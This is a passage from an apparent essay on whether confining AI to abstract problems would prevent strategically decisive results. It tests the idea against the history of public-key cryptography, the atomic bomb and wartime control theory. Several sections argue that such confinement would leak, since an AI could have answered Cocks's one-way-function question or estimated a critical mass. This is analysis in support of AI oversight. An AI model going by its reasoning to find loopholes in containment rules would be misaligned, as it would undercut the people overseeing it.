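Anyone who finds φ(n) can factor n, so looking for φ(n) directly doesn't avoid the difficulty of factoring. With n = 33 and φ(n) = 20, the sum of the primes is 33 − 20 + 1 = 14. The square of their difference is 14² − 4 × 33 = 64, so the difference is 8 and the primes are 11 and 3. An enemy who found d could also factor n, by an argument in Gary Miller's work connecting prime numbers to the Riemann hypothesis. But Rivest and colleagues could not prove that every method of reading the messages would reveal the factors.

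No one could prove that factoring was hard, either. Rivest and colleagues argued that three hundred years of work by famous mathematicians, including Fermat and Legendre, had already partly tested the scheme. Rivest was more cautious in his later lecture, where he said the difficulty of factoring had not been well studied at the time. Both statements can be true, since most of those mathematicians worked without computers and none was trying to break a code. RSA thus relied on a theorem from pure mathematics and on mathematicians' long failure to find an easy way to factor large numbers.

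### The same discoveries at GCHQ

Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), Britain's signals intelligence agency, already had these ideas. In the 1960s its employee James Ellis was thinking about the huge quantities of secret keys that the armed forces had to distribute. He writes in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that everyone considered secure communication without a shared secret impossible, so nobody looked for a way to do it.

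Ellis changed his mind after reading a 1944 Bell Telephone report about a way to protect telephone calls. The listener would add noise to the line that only the listener could then subtract. The listener had taken part in the encryption, and Ellis wondered whether the same method could work for written messages. He thought of the question in bed one night and proved in a few minutes that it was possible.

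Ellis's proof used three tables, which an enemy could also possess. The recipient looks up a secret random number in the first table and sends the entry found there. The sender uses that entry and the message to look up a coded text in the second table. The recipient then uses the coded text and the secret number to find the message in the third. Such tables could exist in principle but would be impossibly large. Ellis's January 1970 paper, *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption*, therefore claimed only that a theoretical solution existed, and left open whether anyone could build a practical system.

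Ellis said that others had to find the practical version because his number theory was weak. One of them was Clifford Cocks, who joined GCHQ in 1973 after starting a doctorate in number theory at Oxford. Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks* tells how a colleague, Nick Patterson, described the problem to him one afternoon in very mathematical terms. Cocks saw that he needed a function that was easy to do and hard to undo. His earlier work made him think of factoring, and he had the basis of a method overnight.

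*A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (Cocks, 1973) described a special case of what is now called RSA, in which e equals n. In the example above, Alice would raise her message to the power 33 instead of 3, and by coincidence the answer would again be 31.

Malcolm Williamson, a colleague and childhood friend of Cocks, found a different method two months later. *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (Williamson, 1974) describes a scheme in which the sender and the recipient each add a layer of encryption and then each remove their own, so the message makes three trips and is encrypted on each one. Williamson later found the simpler exchange that Diffie and Hellman published in 1976. His internal report on it dates from August of that year, although Ellis says Williamson had thought of it much earlier.

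GCHQ made all this public in 1997. The evidence came from the agency's own files, so outsiders' reactions matter. Schneier reported in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that experts believed the claims. According to *Going to War over Prime Numbers*, Diffie accepted that GCHQ had invented his idea in parallel.

The two sets of discoveries come close to a controlled comparison, because nearly the same mathematics was discovered in different circumstances. GCHQ shared Cocks's method with its allies but did not use it at the time. Ellis had wanted to save money on distributing keys, and the special hardware the method needed would have cost too much and run very slowly. Cocks told Chalkdust that this judgment was correct. Schneier (1998), in *Crypto-Gram*, names the STU-III telephone, built in the mid-1980s, as the first military device to use public-key cryptography. By then, Cocks's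 result was at least ten years old, and researchers had long discussed the technique in the open literature.

The comparison also helps show whether the change would have come anyway. Cocks reached his version of RSA about three and a half years before Rivest, Shamir and Adleman. Ralph Merkle, then a student, was working independently on ways to share keys when Diffie and Hellman published. None of these people was indispensable to the mathematics. The public discoverers may have been harder to replace, though, since GCHQ had no plan to publish, and businesses could not have adopted a method they had never heard of.

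### Elliptic curves

An even purer branch of number theory entered cryptography in the following decade. An elliptic curve consists of the solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + 1. Mathematicians have a rule for adding two of its points to get a third. For instance, the line through (0, 1) and (−1, 0) meets the curve again at (2, 3), and reflecting that point in the horizontal axis gives their sum, (2, −3). This operation obeys the familiar rules of addition, so we can add x copies of a point P and call the result xP.

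For cryptography, the coordinates are remainders after division by a large prime. Computing xP is then quick, but on a well-chosen curve nobody knows a quick way to recover x from P and xP. Diffie and Hellman's exchange works here with almost no change. Alice chooses a secret number a and sends aP, Bob chooses b and sends bP, and both can compute abP.

*Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (Koblitz, Koblitz and Menezes, 2008) says that people first studied number-theoretic questions about elliptic curves mainly for aesthetic reasons. In 1984 Hendrik Lenstra circulated a method of factoring numbers with the curves, so their first use in cryptography was in codebreaking. The following year Neal Koblitz and Victor Miller independently proposed using them for encryption.

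Elliptic curves appealed to cryptographers because they allowed shorter keys. The best methods for factoring and for ordinary discrete logarithms look for numbers that break up into small primes. Koblitz and colleagues explain that elliptic curves have no useful equivalent of small primes, so on well-chosen curves an attacker needs roughly √n steps for a group of n points. A curve with about 2²⁵⁶ points would require about 2¹²⁸ steps. By the usual estimates, RSA needs a key of about 3,072 bits for the same protection, twelve times as long as the elliptic-curve key. Shorter keys matter for smart cards and telephones, which have little computing power.

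Elliptic curve cryptography took another sixteen years to be accepted, according to Koblitz and colleagues, one of whom had proposed the idea. Many people at first mistrusted or misunderstood it. The US government included elliptic curves in its standard for digital signatures in 2000, and in 2005 the National Security Agency (NSA) recommended that industry move to them from the older systems.

Cocks had worked on elliptic curves at Oxford under Bryan Birch. He told Chalkdust that he left partly because it would have taken so much work before he could do anything useful in the field. Twelve years later, mathematicians proposed using elliptic curves for public-key cryptography, which Cocks had found a way to do in his first weeks at GCHQ.

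### What else the change needed

Computers were the most obvious part of what had been missing. Diffie and Hellman opened their paper by saying that cheap digital hardware had freed designers from the limits of mechanical devices and made strong encryption affordable for cash dispensers and computer terminals. Even so, RSA was barely practical at first. Rivest recalls that decrypting a message took about 30 seconds on a VAX, a common research computer. The inventors built a special chip that did it in 0.4 seconds. By the time of his lecture, ordinary software was about 2,000 times faster than it had been on the VAX.

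The scheme also needed a newer piece of mathematics, a fast test for primes, without which Euler's theorem would have been of little practical help. Each user has to find two large primes, and Rivest and colleagues recommended 100 digits for each. Primes of that size are common enough that a user would test about 115 random odd numbers before finding one. But testing a number by trying to factor it would take far too long, because the scheme depends on factoring being hard. Rivest and colleagues relied instead on a recent method by Robert Solovay and Volker Strassen, which detects a composite number with probability at least one half on each trial. The chance that a composite number passes 100 trials undetected is at most 1 in 2¹⁰⁰.

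Public-key cryptography then needed users. Cocks told Chalkdust that few people outside governments had a professional interest in cryptography in 1973, and he didn't foresee the internet. Diffie and Hellman wrote for businesses that wanted to replace letters and signed contracts with electronic messages, but Alfred Menezes's division of the history, reported in Certicom's *a brief history*, places the main period of deployment in the 1990s. Hannigan (2016), in *Front doors and strong locks*, a speech he gave as director of GCHQ, attributes the later adoption largely to economics. He says the cost of computing held public keys back in the early years, and the internet then made them essential.

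### Whether other mathematics could have served

If number theory had been no help, inventors could have tried other ideas, several of which were already in print or in preparation by 1976. Merkle's method of sharing a key used no deep mathematics. The two users exchange a large number of possible keys and settle on one, and an eavesdropper has to do much more work than they do to find out which. The eavesdropper's work grows only as the square of the users' work. Diffie and Hellman calculated that, with a practical limit on the data sent, the eavesdropper would need to do about 10,000 times as much work as the users, and perhaps a million times as much if fast data links became cheap. Even a factor of a million is modest, because if the users spent one second computing, an eavesdropper with the same machine would need less than twelve days.

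Digital signatures did not need number theory either. In a scheme by Leslie Lamport, the signer prepares two secret numbers for each binary digit of a message and publishes a scrambled version of each number. To sign, the signer reveals one number from each pair, depending on whether the digit is 0 or 1. The scrambling can use any function that is hard to reverse. The simplest version made messages about a hundred times longer, which was a serious drawback in 1976. Schemes of this family are now among the US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is public-key cryptography designed to resist quantum computers.

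The early rival to number theory as a basis for encryption was the knapsack problem, in which the solver must find which numbers on a list add up to a given total. If the list is 3, 5, 11 and 20 and the total is 28, the answer is 3, 5 and 20. The problem can be very hard when the list is long. Merkle and Hellman built a public-key system on it, but Koblitz and colleagues note that the early knapsack systems were broken within a few years. Users could also have done without new cryptography by making first contact through a central point, but Diffie and Hellman had examined this option and judged it less secure and less convenient.

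In the late 1970s, number theory was hard to replace in cryptography. Rivest and colleagues knew of no other function that did everything theirs did, and they hoped people would find alternatives in case theirs failed. Several now exist. The main replacements for RSA and elliptic curves use lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Number theorists had studied lattices since the nineteenth century, so this mathematics was once pure too. Without Euler's theorem, the world would probably still have got public-key cryptography, but some years later and in a clumsier form.

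### Who gained and who lost

Public-key cryptography added less to governments' secrecy than one might expect, because they could already communicate secretly. The one-time pad, a random key as long as the message and used only once, is unbreakable, and a state that could afford enough couriers to deliver the keys could use it before public keys existed. Public keys made secret communication cheaper and more convenient for armies.

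The large gain went to everyone else. Hannigan said that encryption had changed from a tool superpower blocs used to gain an advantage over each other into a protection for individuals, and that almost every aspect of life online relied on public keys. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* calls Diffie and Hellman's ideas the foundation of most security protocols regularly used on the internet. Companies gained some protection against foreign governments that wanted their designs, although thieves still steal a great deal by getting into computers that store documents unencrypted.

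Intelligence agencies lost easy access to the same traffic. In 1976 Diffie and Hellman complained that governments held a nearly total monopoly on cryptography. Forty years later Hannigan complained that terrorists and criminals could hide by using the same encrypted services as everyone else. He had a reason to stress the loss, since he was asking technology companies for help. But he opposed banning or weakening encryption, and he did not think the agencies were helpless. British law could already require a company to hand over readable data where practicable.

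The case meets the definition of a strategically decisive result, though less clearly than its fame suggests. An agency that taps a foreign cable today collects much business and private traffic that it cannot read, and without public keys much of that traffic would probably have travelled unprotected. This changed what states can do to one another, but the change came gradually, over the 1990s and afterwards, and no single theorem produced it.

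The later dependence on public-key cryptography may matter more than the secrecy. Public-key methods are slow, so computers use them mainly to agree on an ordinary secret key, which then protects the rest of the conversation. Rivest and colleagues had already suggested this arrangement. An enemy who can break the first step can read everything after it. For many years that step depended on two problems, factoring and the discrete logarithm. Koblitz and colleagues recall that this was disconcerting even in the 1980s, because the best methods for solving the two problems were so similar that progress on one was likely to bring progress on the other.

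In 1970 a fast method of factoring would have delighted number theorists and affected hardly anyone else, but the same result would have been an emergency once banks and governments relied on RSA. In August 2015 the NSA publicly warned of the need for post-quantum cryptography, and Koblitz and Menezes set out to explain that statement in *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma*.

### Work chosen for having no use

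Most number theory has found no practical use, even when mathematicians had good reason to look for one. Koblitz's *Stormy Marriage* describes how some mathematicians in the 1990s cited connections with cryptography, real or imagined, to get more support and funding. Others often found these claims far-fetched. If mathematicians with funding at stake often could not convincingly connect their work to cryptography, a theorem picked at random is unlikely to matter to a state.

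That is some comfort to supporters of confining AI to abstract problems, but it describes the average theorem, and strategy depends on the exceptions. Whether a theorem had a use also depended more on circumstances than on the mathematics. Fermat's theorem was the same in 1977 as in 1640, but by 1977 people had computers and wanted to send each other secrets. The first success then changed how they saw the rest of the subject. Koblitz and colleagues credit Lenstra's factoring method with starting a search for cryptographic uses of many kinds of pure mathematics that nobody had considered for that purpose. A rule that allows AI to work on problems because they have no known use would have to be reviewed whenever circumstances changed.

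The GCHQ story raises a harder problem for confinement, because some of the work after 1970 was still abstract. Patterson asked Cocks for a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret. A confined AI would have been allowed to work on that question, even though it would have been barred from engineering. Cocks, who did not know how many people had already failed, answered it in one evening. Computing was then too expensive for his answer to be used, but its price has since fallen so far that an ordinary phone runs such methods many times a day.

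## Nuclear physics and the atomic bomb: how much did theory do alone?

The physics behind the atomic bomb took a much larger effort to put to use than Cocks's encryption method, which had to wait for computing to become cheap. In December 1938 nobody knew that a uranium nucleus could split, but by August 1945 two bombs that split nuclei had destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Physicists worked out some of the intermediate steps on paper in a few days, but other steps required experiments, and the most expensive step was building the factories.

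### From the neutron to fission

A nucleus contains protons, which carry a positive electric charge, and neutrons, which carry none. James Chadwick discovered the neutron by experiment at Cambridge in 1932. Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the nucleus, had suggested that a neutral particle might consist of a proton and an electron bound together. But by 1934, according to the American Physical Society, physicists had established that the neutron was a new fundamental particle. A nucleus repels protons but not neutrons, so neutrons gave experimenters a much better way to get inside it.

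In 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome fired neutrons at uranium, the heaviest element then known, hoping to make heavier ones. *A Brief History of the Delayed Discovery of Nuclear Fission* (Holden, 1989) dates the first splitting of uranium to experiments that year, although nobody recognized it. The German chemist Ida Noddack soon suggested in print that the nucleus might have broken into large pieces. Holden writes that no one, including Noddack, took the idea seriously, and that recognition took about five more years.

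Accepted theory helped delay the discovery of fission. In Berlin in 1938, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that bombarded uranium produced something that behaved like either radium or barium, which are chemically very similar. Radium has only four fewer protons than uranium, but a uranium nucleus would have to lose about 100 particles at once to become barium. In *The Discovery of Fission*, an American Institute of Physics exhibit that includes recordings of the participants, Hahn recalls that barium "was prohibited by the physicists". He and Strassmann therefore kept looking for a mistake in their work. Someone reasoning only from the accepted theory would probably have ruled out fission.

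Hahn wrote about the puzzle to Lise Meitner, a physicist who had worked with him for about thirty years. Meitner, who was of Jewish ancestry, had fled to Sweden that July. Her nephew Otto Frisch, also a physicist, visited her at Christmas, and they discussed the letter. They remembered Niels Bohr's idea that a nucleus behaves like a drop of liquid. A drop that is hit hard enough can stretch, narrow in the middle and break in two. The two halves of a nucleus would both be positively charged, so they would fly apart with far more energy than any process then known could release from a single atom.

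This explanation was theoretical and took a few days and no equipment. But Meitner and Frisch were explaining a result that the chemists already had, and Frisch went straight back to Copenhagen to test it. He built a small detector in about two days, looked for the unusually large electrical pulses that the fragments should cause, and found them by three in the morning.

Meitner's part also shows how hard it is to separate theorists from experimenters. According to another AIP account, private letters show that she made essential contributions to the Berlin work until the end. German policy prevented her from signing the chemists' paper, and Hahn later distanced the discovery from her and from physics.

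### Theory and measurement in 1939 and 1940

Physicists next asked whether the neutrons from one fission could cause others. If each fission leads to two more, one fission becomes 1,024 after ten rounds. Leo Szilard had imagined such a chain reaction years earlier, but he didn't know of an element that would sustain one.

Nobody could calculate from theory how many neutrons a fission would release, so physicists had to measure it. Three teams had done so by March 1939, one in Paris and two at Columbia University in New York, according to AIP's *Nuclear Fission, 1938-1942*. All three found enough neutrons to make a chain reaction possible, and without a chain reaction fission would have had no practical use.

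In February 1939, Bohr supplied the next important piece of theory. Natural uranium is a mixture of forms that differ slightly in mass, and he proposed that one rare form caused much of the fission observed until then. The forms are chemically identical, which makes them very hard to separate, so it took a year to check his idea. Alfred Nier at the University of Minnesota separated tiny samples in February 1940, and physicists at Columbia used them to confirm Bohr's proposal.

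Bohr also worked with John Wheeler, a young physicist at Princeton, on a fuller theory. *The Mechanism of Nuclear Fission* appeared in September 1939, the month the war began in Europe, in a journal anyone could buy. AIP describes it as consolidating and extending both the theory and the experiments. The most substantial theoretical work in the sequence, it developed the liquid-drop model into an account of which nuclei split and why, but it did not settle whether anyone could make a bomb.

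In May 1940 Louis Turner, another Princeton physicist, predicted that uranium could be turned into an element nobody had yet identified, and that this element would also undergo fission. His prediction went well beyond existing experiments. Emilio Segrè and Fermi independently considered the same possibility that December. By March 1941 a group in Berkeley, California, had made the element, now called plutonium, and confirmed the prediction. The theorists were less than a year ahead of the laboratory, and the Berkeley experimenters were already close to the same result by their own route.

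### Did relativity lead to the bomb?

The theory most often credited with the bomb is much older than this work. Albert Einstein derived E = mc² in 1905 from thinking about light and motion. In 1946 *Time* magazine put him on its cover in front of a mushroom cloud with the equation written on it. If the popular story were true, that equation would have led to the most destructive weapon of the century.

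The equation E = mc² gives the energy E equivalent to a mass m, where c is the speed of light. For one gram, this is 0.001 × (3 × 10⁸)², or 9 × 10¹³ joules. That is 25 million kilowatt-hours, enough electricity for over 2,000 American homes for a year. The result is the same for a gram of any material, including sand, which nobody knows how to make into a bomb. The equation doesn't show which materials might release some of their energy or how to make them do it.

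*A bomb without Einstein?* (Wellerstein, 2014) compares the role of E = mc² in the atomic bomb to that of Newton's laws in ballistic missiles. The laws apply, but nobody could get a missile by studying them. Wellerstein traces the discovery of fission to research on radioactivity. The Curies, Rutherford and Frederick Soddy were already studying the large energies released by radioactivity shortly before Einstein published the equation in 1905. Rutherford's later work led to Chadwick's discovery of the neutron, Fermi bombarded uranium with neutrons, and Hahn and Strassmann followed up Fermi's experiments.

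Physicists could estimate the energy of fission without Einstein's equation. The two fragments repel each other electrically, and their charges and the distance between them determine how much energy they gain. Meitner and Frisch (1939) made this estimate in *Disintegration of Uranium by Neutrons*, then checked it with Einstein's equation, noting that the difference in mass between uranium and lighter elements could account for the energy. Robert Serber, who gave the introductory lectures at the Los Alamos laboratory, wrote that relativistic effects are too small to matter significantly in the dynamics of fission.

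A reader named James Charbonneau objected that the electrical calculation in Wellerstein's account gives only an estimate. He argued that an accurate theory of nuclear reactions has to include the nucleus's binding energy, and therefore the relation between mass and energy. The abstract of a talk to physicists, *Is Einstein the Father of the Atomic Bomb*, partly answers him by explaining that the idea of binding energy predates relativity, although Einstein's work gave it a new interpretation. Charbonneau is right that modern nuclear physics uses E = mc² constantly, but the historical evidence is that the equation did not lead anyone to fission.

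Einstein's other connection with the bomb was political. On August 2, 1939, he signed a letter, drafted by Szilard, warning President Franklin Roosevelt that Germany might develop extremely powerful bombs. Roosevelt set up a committee on uranium that October, which the US Department of Energy calls the first of many decisions that led to the bomb. But the committee's report of November 1, 1939, had little immediate effect. According to the Nuclear Museum, Roosevelt read it and wanted it kept on file, where it stayed for several months. The first money released for experiments was $6,000.

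Wellerstein thinks little would have changed if Einstein had never written his letter. Its value came from his fame, and the project later kept him out. According to the American Museum of Natural History's *The Manhattan Project*, the project's scientists were not even allowed to consult him, because officials considered his politics a security risk.

### The Frisch–Peierls memorandum

A six-page paper from March 1940 is a much better example of theory affecting a government. Frisch had moved to the University of Birmingham, in England, and wrote it there with Rudolf Peierls, a physicist from Germany. Britain classed both men as enemy aliens.

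At that time, physicists who had considered a uranium bomb usually assumed that it would need an impossibly large amount of material. One said that nobody could build it "without turning the whole country into a factory". Frisch and Peierls asked how much of the rare form of uranium a bomb would need if somebody could obtain it pure. They used published theory and estimates of quantities that nobody had yet measured well, and calculated that the amount was far smaller than people had assumed. Lee (2022) explains in *Crucial?* that this made a bomb seem possible, though still remote.

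The second part of the memorandum covered strategy and was written for people without scientific training. Frisch and Peierls warned that radioactive material would kill many civilians, which they thought might make the weapon unsuitable for Britain to use. They also warned that Germany might be developing one. More than five years before a nuclear weapon existed, they described nuclear deterrence, arguing that the best defense would be the threat to reply with a similar bomb.

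*Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) finds that the memorandum's main figure was far too low, although its analysis was fundamentally sound. Measurements in Washington in March 1941 raised the estimate only slightly, so the size of the error was not obvious for some time.

A calculation like this can be badly wrong and still lead to the right decision. Suppose a town believes that a bridge would cost a thousand times its budget. An engineer calculates that it would cost a tenth of the budget, and the true figure is half. The engineer's estimate is off by a factor of five, but it correctly shows that the town can afford the bridge. Frisch and Peierls were right in the same sense. They changed the question from whether a bomb was possible to whether a country could produce the material in time.

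### How governments came to believe it

The memorandum alone did not convince the British government. Frisch and Peierls gave it to Mark Oliphant, the head of their department, who passed it to Henry Tizard, an influential scientific adviser. Tizard told the War Cabinet there was very little chance of anything of real military significance. A committee of scientists, known as MAUD, nevertheless spent more than a year examining the idea. It could draw on new experiments and engineering studies, including Franz Simon's estimate that a plant to separate uranium would cost £5 million. In the summer of 1941 the committee concluded that a bomb was feasible, although very costly, and could be ready in time to affect the war.

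Winston Churchill then became the first national leader to approve a program to build an atomic weapon. He said he was quite content with the existing explosives but did not want to stand in the way of improvement.

American officials had reached a different conclusion from much the same physics. By early 1941 their uranium committee thought that a bomb was possible in theory but unlikely to be built soon. The British sent over MAUD's findings but got no meaningful response. Oliphant flew to the United States that August, officially to discuss radar, and decided on his own to make sure the Americans understood the findings. He found the committee's chairman, Lyman Briggs, preoccupied with secrecy. In September he showed the memorandum to Ernest Lawrence, a leading physicist in Berkeley. Szilard later joked that Congress should give Oliphant a medal for meddling.

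On October 9, 1941, Vannevar Bush, who directed much of America's wartime research, described the British findings to Roosevelt, who told him to move as quickly as possible but not to begin production without further permission. An American review confirmed the main conclusions in November, and Roosevelt returned it with a handwritten "OK" in January 1942, according to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*. By then the attack on Pearl Harbor had brought the country into the war.

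*The Manhattan Project*, an official history, credits the MAUD report with turning the American effort around. The committee behind the report had high standing with Bush and the President, and it offered specific plans. The short calculation began to change minds, but the committee had to check it, and trusted people had to take the result to those with money. Roosevelt's note came nearly two years after the memorandum.

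### The industry that the theory needed

The US Army set up the Manhattan Engineer District, usually called the Manhattan Project, in June 1942. That December, an experiment by Fermi's team in Chicago produced the first sustained chain reaction. Most of what followed was construction and production on a scale that physicists had never seen.

The Manhattan Project's own personnel records show that employment peaked at 125,310 in June 1944 (Wellerstein 2013, *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*). Because turnover was high, Wellerstein estimates that about half a million people, or one American in 250, had worked on the project by August 1945. The great majority built or ran plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State. Los Alamos, the laboratory where the famous physicists worked, had a couple of thousand employees at most in these records.

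Spending followed the same pattern. In November 1941 the American review estimated that separating enough uranium would cost $50 million to $100 million. Bush later guessed $400 million for the whole project, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Don’t Need Another Manhattan Project*. It actually cost about $2 billion, a little under 1% of what the United States spent on the war. According to official accounts that a reader posted under Wellerstein's article, the project spent $111 million in August 1944 alone, more than the top of the 1941 estimate for uranium separation.

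The physicists were right that a rich country could build a bomb during the war, but their theory gave little idea of how much labor it would take. Wellerstein mentions estimates that the Soviet Union later used about 600,000 people to build its first bomb, even though it started with knowledge the Americans had lacked, including the fact that such a bomb would work.

The need for large plants is a much weaker check on a government at war than on anyone else. No individual or small group could have built them, which supporters of confining AI to abstract problems could find reassuring. But this did not restrain the United States, because the government wanted the bomb and was paying for it. It also hid the work well, taking the early money from funds under Roosevelt's control and turning away members of Congress who tried to investigate.

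The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on August 6, 1945, and another on Nagasaki three days later. The American Museum of Natural History estimates that 200,000 people had died in the two cities by the end of the year.

### Germany had much the same physics

Fission was discovered in Berlin, and Germany began organizing research on uranium in April 1939, before Britain or the United States had a comparable program. That June, Siegfried Flügge, Hahn's assistant, published an article on practical uses of nuclear energy, including its explosive potential. Werner Heisenberg, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, joined the German effort. German physicists also had access to Bohr and Wheeler's theory.

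Yet Scientific American's *What Was the Manhattan Project?* says Germany "didn't get far". In early 1942 the German army concluded that the research would not produce a weapon in time to affect the war and handed the program to a civilian research council. German physicists continued on a small scale but had not achieved a sustained chain reaction when the war ended. Roosevelt approved the American work that same winter. The two governments had access to similar theory but made opposite judgments about how soon it could be useful.

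The comparison is good evidence that the published theory was not enough, but it does not show which missing factor mattered most, because Germany differed from the United States in several ways at once. Its industry was smaller, under greater strain and within range of enemy bombers. For a time, its leaders expected to win quickly with the weapons they had. It had also lost many of its best scientists, including Meitner, Frisch, Peierls and Szilard, who had settled abroad because of Nazi rule. Fermi had left Fascist Italy for New York.

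The German program never came close to producing a bomb, but Germany's access to the theory helped bring about one in the United States. Fear of a German bomb persuaded scientists to warn their governments and governments to pay for the work. AIP argues that physicists would not have obtained the money and staff they needed without that fear.

### The Nth Country Experiment

By 1964 four countries had nuclear weapons, and China was about to become the fifth. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy had warned of a world with 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. American officials wanted to know whether secrecy could prevent this, or whether a country could design a bomb without access to secret information.

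The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in California hired young physicists who knew no nuclear secrets to see whether they could produce a credible weapon design. *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns* (Burr, 2003) names two of them, David Dobson and Robert Selden, who had recently completed their doctorates. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) counts three participants. The project ended in 1967. It concluded, according to the National Security Archive's *Nuclear Proliferation and the Nth Country Experiment* (2025), that a government with limited resources could develop a credible weapon.

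If a few newcomers could supply the knowledge, something else must have kept most countries from having a bomb. Burr considers access to the nuclear material the most significant barrier. The later record fits this view, since nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy feared. But treaties, alliances and many governments' decisions not to try also help explain the number.

The experiment is limited as evidence because the participants worked only on paper, so nobody learned whether an inexperienced country could have carried out the plan. They also began nearly twenty years after Hiroshima, when they had a large published literature and knew that a bomb was possible. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, testified in 1945 that the biggest secret was that "the thing went off". Frisch and Peierls lacked that knowledge, and their main contribution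 was to remove the doubt about whether a bomb was possible. Theory mattered most to the first country to build a bomb and much less to those that followed.

### The bomb and the three tests

The bomb was strategically decisive. Historians still argue about whether it was needed to make Japan surrender, but a state that could destroy a city with one aircraft could threaten its enemies in a way no state could before.

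It is much less clear that the result was theoretical. Experiments revealed the neutron, fission and the number of neutrons released, and theorists had mistakenly ruled out the most important of these. The explanation of fission, Bohr's proposal about the rare form of uranium and the Frisch–Peierls calculation were theory, but each depended on recent experiments. Unlike Euler's theorem, which could be proved without instruments, the fact that uranium splits could not have been discovered in 1932 by thought alone.

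Other physicists would soon have discovered fission if the Germans had not. Luis Alvarez and Philip Abelson, in Berkeley, had been bombarding uranium before news of the German discovery arrived. Lawrence later wrote that if the Germans had kept it secret, his laboratory would have discovered fission within a few weeks.

The memorandum's effect is harder to judge. Wellerstein thinks that without the push from Britain, the United States would probably not have had a bomb ready by the summer of 1945. Lee concludes that the Americans would have built one before Germany with or without British support. Both could be right, because Germany was so far behind that an American bomb in 1947 would still have come first, though the war would almost certainly have been over by then. If Wellerstein is right, a six-page calculation affected whether anyone used nuclear weapons in the Second World War, even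 though other physicists would surely have made the same calculation before long.

Building the bomb also required half a million workers, $2 billion, scarce material and a government frightened enough to pay for it. The bomb is therefore a poor example of theory being decisive on its own, and a poor guide to fields where applying a result takes only a computer.

The effect of confining AI to abstract problems depends largely on what counts as abstract. An AI restricted to pure mathematics could not have discovered fission or measured its neutrons. But a broader rule that also allows science, like the one Hubinger described for STEM AI, could have let an AI in 1940 calculate how much of a pure substance will sustain a chain reaction. That is a question in theoretical physics, and it can be stated without mentioning any machine, place or person. Two people answered it with published theory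 and rough guesses, and their answer was good enough to start a government inquiry.

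## Control theory and aiming weapons: did theory lead or follow?

Control theory had closer ties to the armed forces than number theory or prewar nuclear physics did. Much of it dates from the 1940s and 1950s, when officers and defense officials paid mathematicians and engineers to solve problems about aiming and steering. Some of the solutions did little to improve the weapons they were meant for. One of the most useful became famous for helping to steer astronauts to the Moon.

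### How feedback works

In engineering, "feedback" means measuring a quantity and correcting it, as a thermostat does with temperature. The governor of a steam engine does this with speed. Two balls spin on a shaft that the engine turns. If the engine speeds up, the balls swing outward and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. If it slows down, the balls drop and the valve opens.

Correcting an error too strongly makes it grow. Suppose a gun points 8 degrees to the right of its target, and a motor repeatedly turns it back by some multiple of the error. If the multiple is one half, the error shrinks to 4 degrees, then 2, then 1. If the multiple is 2.5, the gun swings back 20 degrees and ends up 12 degrees to the left, then 18 to the right, then 27 to the left. Engineers call the second system unstable. Delays can also cause instability, as in a shower that takes ten seconds to respond to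 the tap.

Much of the mathematics of stability came from the telephone business. Harold Black, Harry Nyquist and Hendrik Bode at Bell Telephone Laboratories studied amplifiers for long-distance lines, which used feedback to reduce distortion but could break into oscillation. In *Datum for its Own Annihilation* (1996), the historian David Mindell describes how Bell engineers later used the same analysis on machines for aiming guns. Here the theory came before the military use, although engineers had developed it for a practical purpose, improving telephone amplifiers.

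### Why a gun must aim ahead

If a heavy shell takes 20 seconds to reach a bomber flying at 300 miles per hour, the gunners have to aim more than a mile and a half ahead of the plane. By 1940 they had mechanical computers, called directors, to work out where to aim.

The simplest method is to measure the aircraft's position and velocity, multiply the velocity by the shell's time of flight, and add the result to the position. But the time of flight depends on where the shell and the aircraft will meet, which is what the director has to calculate. The director therefore starts with a guess for the time of flight, calculates the meeting point, uses that point to get a better time of flight, and repeats until the answer stops changing.

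Small errors in measuring an aircraft's position cause much larger errors in predicting it. Suppose each measurement may be wrong by up to 10 yards. Two measurements a second apart could then give a velocity that is wrong by 20 yards per second, which puts the shell 400 yards off after 20 seconds. If the measurements are ten seconds apart, the worst error falls to 40 yards. But the aircraft may have turned during those ten seconds, which would make the older measurement misleading. Every predictor has to compromise between smoothing out errors and responding quickly to real changes.

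### Wiener and Bigelow's predictor

In September 1940, during the German air raids on Britain, the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote to Vannevar Bush to volunteer for war research (Najafi and Galison, 2003, *The Ontology of the Enemy*). That December, the National Defense Research Committee, which Bush had founded, gave Wiener a contract to study prediction. The electrical engineer Julian Bigelow joined him.

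Their first design followed smooth curves well but overshot enormously when the target turned a corner. Wiener (1942), in *Statistical Method of Prediction in Fire Control*, explains that accuracy on a steady course and stability at a corner pulled in opposite directions. To find the best compromise, he needed a single number that measured how bad a set of predictions was.

He chose the mean square error, which is the average over time of

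(predicted position − actual position)².

A predictor satisfies the least-squares criterion if it minimizes this average. The criterion is mathematically convenient, but Wiener knew that it fitted gunnery badly. He counted a shell that burst within 40 yards of an aircraft as a hit. Suppose one method misses by 30, 30, 30 and 200 yards and another misses by 50 yards every time. The first method scores three hits and the second scores none, but the second looks far better under the criterion because its mean square error is 2,500, compared with 10,675 for the first.

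The design relied on statistics of past flights. The most important was autocorrelation, which measures how strongly a quantity at one moment is related to the same quantity some seconds later. For example, if an aircraft that is 100 yards off its average course is typically 60 yards off in the same direction 20 seconds later, the best simple prediction is 0.6 times the present deviation. Wiener's version for the gunnery tests used eleven positions at one-second intervals:

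predicted position in 20 seconds = w₀X₀ + w₁X₁ + … + w₁₀X₁₀

Here X₀ is the present position, X₁ is the position one second ago, and so on. The autocorrelations determine the weights w₀ to w₁₀ that minimize the mean square error.

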